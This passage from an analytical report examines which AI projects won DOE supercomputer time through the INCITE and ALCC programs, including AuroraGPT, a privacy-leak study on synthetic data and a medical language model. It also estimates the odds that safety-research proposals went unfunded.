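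Oumi is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. The four co-investigators on its ALCC award come from universities, and none is listed at a DOE laboratory. An outside organization can therefore win ALCC time for alignment work without a laboratory partner, although it must still name a sponsor.

The project also avoids the difficulty of porting code, since Polaris and Perlmutter both have NVIDIA GPUs. With four A100s per node, the award comes to 990,000 GPU-hours. By INCITE's conversion for Polaris, that equals roughly 124,000 node-hours on Aurora, which is between typical discretionary and INCITE awards. The award shows that a project of this size and subject can win ALCC time, though one example doesn't prove that ALCC regularly makes awards of this size.

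#### Measuring leaks of private data

Hanson's team is studying how much sensitive information can leak when a language model is trained on a synthetic "twin" of private data, a set of invented records that resemble the real ones. The team is also studying whether someone could recover private facts by combining synthetic health records with synthetic data on people's movements, and how institutions with different computers can best train a model together on sensitive data. The experiments run in Citadel, the protected system on Frontier.

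The project counts as safety research because two of its three questions measure a risk of using AI. It also clearly fit DOE's work, because it supports the department's preparations for biological threats, which depend on learning quickly from health data that hospitals can't freely share. A safety team proposing very similar experiments without that connection might have had a much weaker application.

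The plan in the summary is a set of questions, and the answers could easily be disappointing. But the team can probably specify most of the tests in advance. It would create the synthetic data, train models on it and try to extract private information. If the models leak badly, the team may want to try new protections, and it's unclear from the summary whether the 200,000 node-hours would cover them.

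#### Safety questions inside larger projects

Menon's team is training language models to write and improve code for supercomputers. As part of this work, it plans to develop ways to measure how particular training examples influence a model's output. These methods could also help the team in the earlier example, which trains 50 models so that it can find out which data causes a harmful behavior. If the methods worked well, that team might need to retrain far fewer models.

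One of Menon's co-investigators is David Bau, a well-known interpretability researcher at Northeastern University. The project's benefit to DOE, however, is better software, and it will test its models on a collection of scientific programs that the department already maintains. Joining a project like this looks like a good way for interpretability researchers to get computing time, but they have to work on models and data that serve the main project, and they could lose their share of the hours if training takes longer than expected.

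Mahoney's project, SciGPT, is closer to basic research on AI. It aims to build a general model for scientific data. According to its summary, researchers lack scaling laws for such models (rules for how performance changes with size and data), and existing models often do badly on inputs unlike their training data. A safety team studying whether a monitoring method still works as models grow would need similar experiments. SciGPT's result would be useful to several sciences, which probably makes it easier to justify to DOE than a result about monitoring.

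#### A second award that followed from the first

Crivelli's INCITE project has the clearest published results of the five. With an earlier INCITE allocation, her team trained two language models, with 1.62 billion and 13.6 billion parameters, on more than 20 years of health records from millions of US veterans. The team is now adapting the models to four medical uses. The models can process only 4,096 tokens at a time, about 3% of an average patient's history, which commonly exceeds 126,000 tokens.

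For 2026, the team won computing time to build a 100-billion-parameter model that can handle much longer records. The team will use the model to identify patients at high risk of suicide and predict how frailty develops. It also plans to develop explanations of the model's behavior for doctors.

INCITE lists the 2026 award as new, not as a renewal. The team seems to have changed its plan between awards, using what it learned from one to design a larger project for the next. An exploratory safety team could do the same if its questions stayed relevant through another application cycle. It would need to identify a concrete limitation. Reviewers can assess "our models can read only 3% of the record" much more easily than "our features were hard to interpret".

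### AuroraGPT's growing allocation

AuroraGPT, led by Rick Stevens and Ian Foster of Argonne, is the strongest evidence that INCITE will support work on general AI models. For 2025 it received 770,000 node-hours on Aurora and 150,000 on Polaris, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility. Its 2026 renewal provides 75,000 node-hours on Polaris and 3 million on Aurora, about a tenth of all the time INCITE awarded on Aurora.

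The team plans to collect scientific data and train models with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters. It will then train them further to follow instructions, including with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. The last main task is to test them on scientific work. The 2026 summary doesn't report results from the first year.

Some of this work is quite exploratory. INCITE's summary calls AuroraGPT an "ambitious pilot project" and includes research into how modeling choices affect scientific reasoning. The team can't know the best choices in advance, but it can still estimate its node-hours because every likely answer leads to more training on the same machine with much the same software. An interpretability team, by contrast, may discover that it needs only a simple probe, which would greatly change how much computing time it needs.

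AuroraGPT also had advantages that an outside group can't copy. Argonne runs Aurora, and the project's summary describes the models as the kind DOE's AI plans call for. Its success shows that general language models are an acceptable subject, but it is weak evidence of how INCITE would judge a university team that wanted to study deception. Such a team might do better to ask AuroraGPT's leaders for access to their models and training data. Copies of the models saved during training would be valuable for interpretability, and the safety team would need far fewer node-hours of its own.

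### DOE laboratories lead most of the AI-model projects

The two lists include 21 projects that mainly build AI models or study their safety. DOE laboratories lead 16 of them (76%), compared with 34 of the other 101 projects (34%). Universities lead three, all in INCITE, and companies lead two, both in ALCC.

The two companies are Oumi and Microsurgeonbot. Microsurgeonbot received 685,000 node-hours on each of Frontier and Aurora to develop AI for managing satellite traffic and detecting faults in fusion reactors. The project summary lists no co-investigators. DOE will evidently give an outside company a large ALCC award when the application is close to the department's interests.

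Nine of INCITE's ten AI-model projects have a leader or co-investigator at a DOE laboratory, although the program doesn't require a laboratory partner. The tenth is a drug discovery project led from Sorbonne University, and its other members come from the same university and a pharmaceutical company.

A partner at a laboratory probably helps, because staff there know the machines and are more likely to have tested code. But the lists can't show how much, because laboratory researchers may apply more often and university AI groups may prefer NVIDIA machines elsewhere. A safety team that already knows someone suitable at Oak Ridge or Argonne should ask them to join, but adding a name for appearances is unlikely to persuade anyone.

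### How open-ended the winning plans were

The summaries show that INCITE accepts projects in which early results determine later runs. They don't include milestone tables, so they give only a rough idea of how much a plan could change.

Noa Marom's project at Carnegie Mellon has 1 million node-hours on Aurora to search for materials for solar cells and displays. The team uses machine-learning models to choose which materials to simulate, then uses the results to improve the models before choosing the next group. The team can't list all the materials at the start, but it can state how it will choose them and estimate the computing time each round will need.

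The computing time needed for Giuseppe Barca's drug discovery project at the Australian National University is less predictable. A neural network estimates the forces between atoms, and the software switches to a slower, more exact calculation when an estimate is too uncertain. The node-hours needed therefore depend partly on how often it switches. INCITE renewed the project for 2026 with 395,700 node-hours on Frontier.

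An interpretability team could describe its suppression tests in a similar way. It might test 100 features, use the results to choose the next 100, and stop when three rounds in a row find nothing useful. The team would know the method and the computing time per round in advance, even though it couldn't yet name the features. This approach works well for projects that repeat one kind of experiment. It doesn't help much if the team would respond to a negative result by retraining models instead of suppressing features, because that changes the software and the computing time as well as the target.

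Another physics project has used several allocations in stages. Peter Petreczky's team at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which studies the matter formed when heavy atomic nuclei collide, first ran smaller simulations with time from NERSC, ALCC and other sources, partly to learn how much computing the large ones would need. It is now using 1 million INCITE node-hours on Frontier for the large simulations. A safety team could do the same, although it would have to win several awards and wait between them.

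There is very little evidence on how AI-model projects do at renewal. Of the 19 renewals on the 2026 list, only AuroraGPT mainly builds an AI model. The other nine AI-model projects are new. Their results and any changes of direction should appear over the next year or two, as the teams publish and apply again.

The ALCC projects are further along. Their one-year awards began on July 1, 2025, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, so most should have finished using their time by now. Researchers usually acknowledge the supercomputer they used in their papers. Comparing those papers with the original project summaries would show which projects kept to their plans and might reveal safety experiments that the summaries didn't mention.

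### The proposals nobody can see

None of the 2026 INCITE winners is a safety project. INCITE doesn't publish the proposals it rejects, so it's unclear whether safety teams applied and lost or didn't apply, perhaps because they decided their work didn't fit.

A simple calculation narrows this down a little. New proposals had a 46% chance of success that year. If safety proposals had the same chance and the decisions were independent, the probability that all of them failed would be:

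0.54ⁿ, where n is the number of safety proposals

The chance that every proposal fails is about 16% for three proposals, 5% for five and 0.2% for ten. Three failures could therefore easily be bad luck, but INCITE probably didn't receive many safety proposals with an ordinary chance of winning. It could have received none, two or three that were unlucky, or a larger number that reviewers consistently ranked low. If each proposal's chance of success were only 23%, five proposals would all fail about 27% of the time.

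The lack of awards to safety projects may reflect a lack of applications, so it is not evidence of prejudice against safety. Many safety projects are too small for INCITE, and a team that understood the rules might sensibly not apply. Other teams may not know that the program accepts AI projects, or may not want to port their code.

INCITE gave AuroraGPT 3 million node-hours, so it doesn't reject large language model projects in general. ALCC doesn't exclude all work on alignment or the risks of AI, since it chose Oumi's and Hanson's projects. An applicant can cite these awards to show that these subjects are eligible, but not that they are priorities.

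Hanson's and Menon's projects both help with work DOE already does, which is consistent with the importance of mission fit in ALCC's rules. But some rejected proposals may have had equally good connections to DOE and lost for other reasons. Without seeing the rejected proposals, nobody can estimate how much the connection improved the winners' chances.

INCITE could answer much of this by publishing the number of proposals and awards for each type of AI research, without naming applicants. Safety teams could also share their rejected proposals and the reviewers' comments. Even five sets of comments would be useful. If most reviewers said that the work could run on a smaller machine, future applicants would know to choose another program or propose a larger experiment. If reviewers praised the experiments but doubted the importance of the question, applicants would be wasting their time by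 improving their scaling tests.
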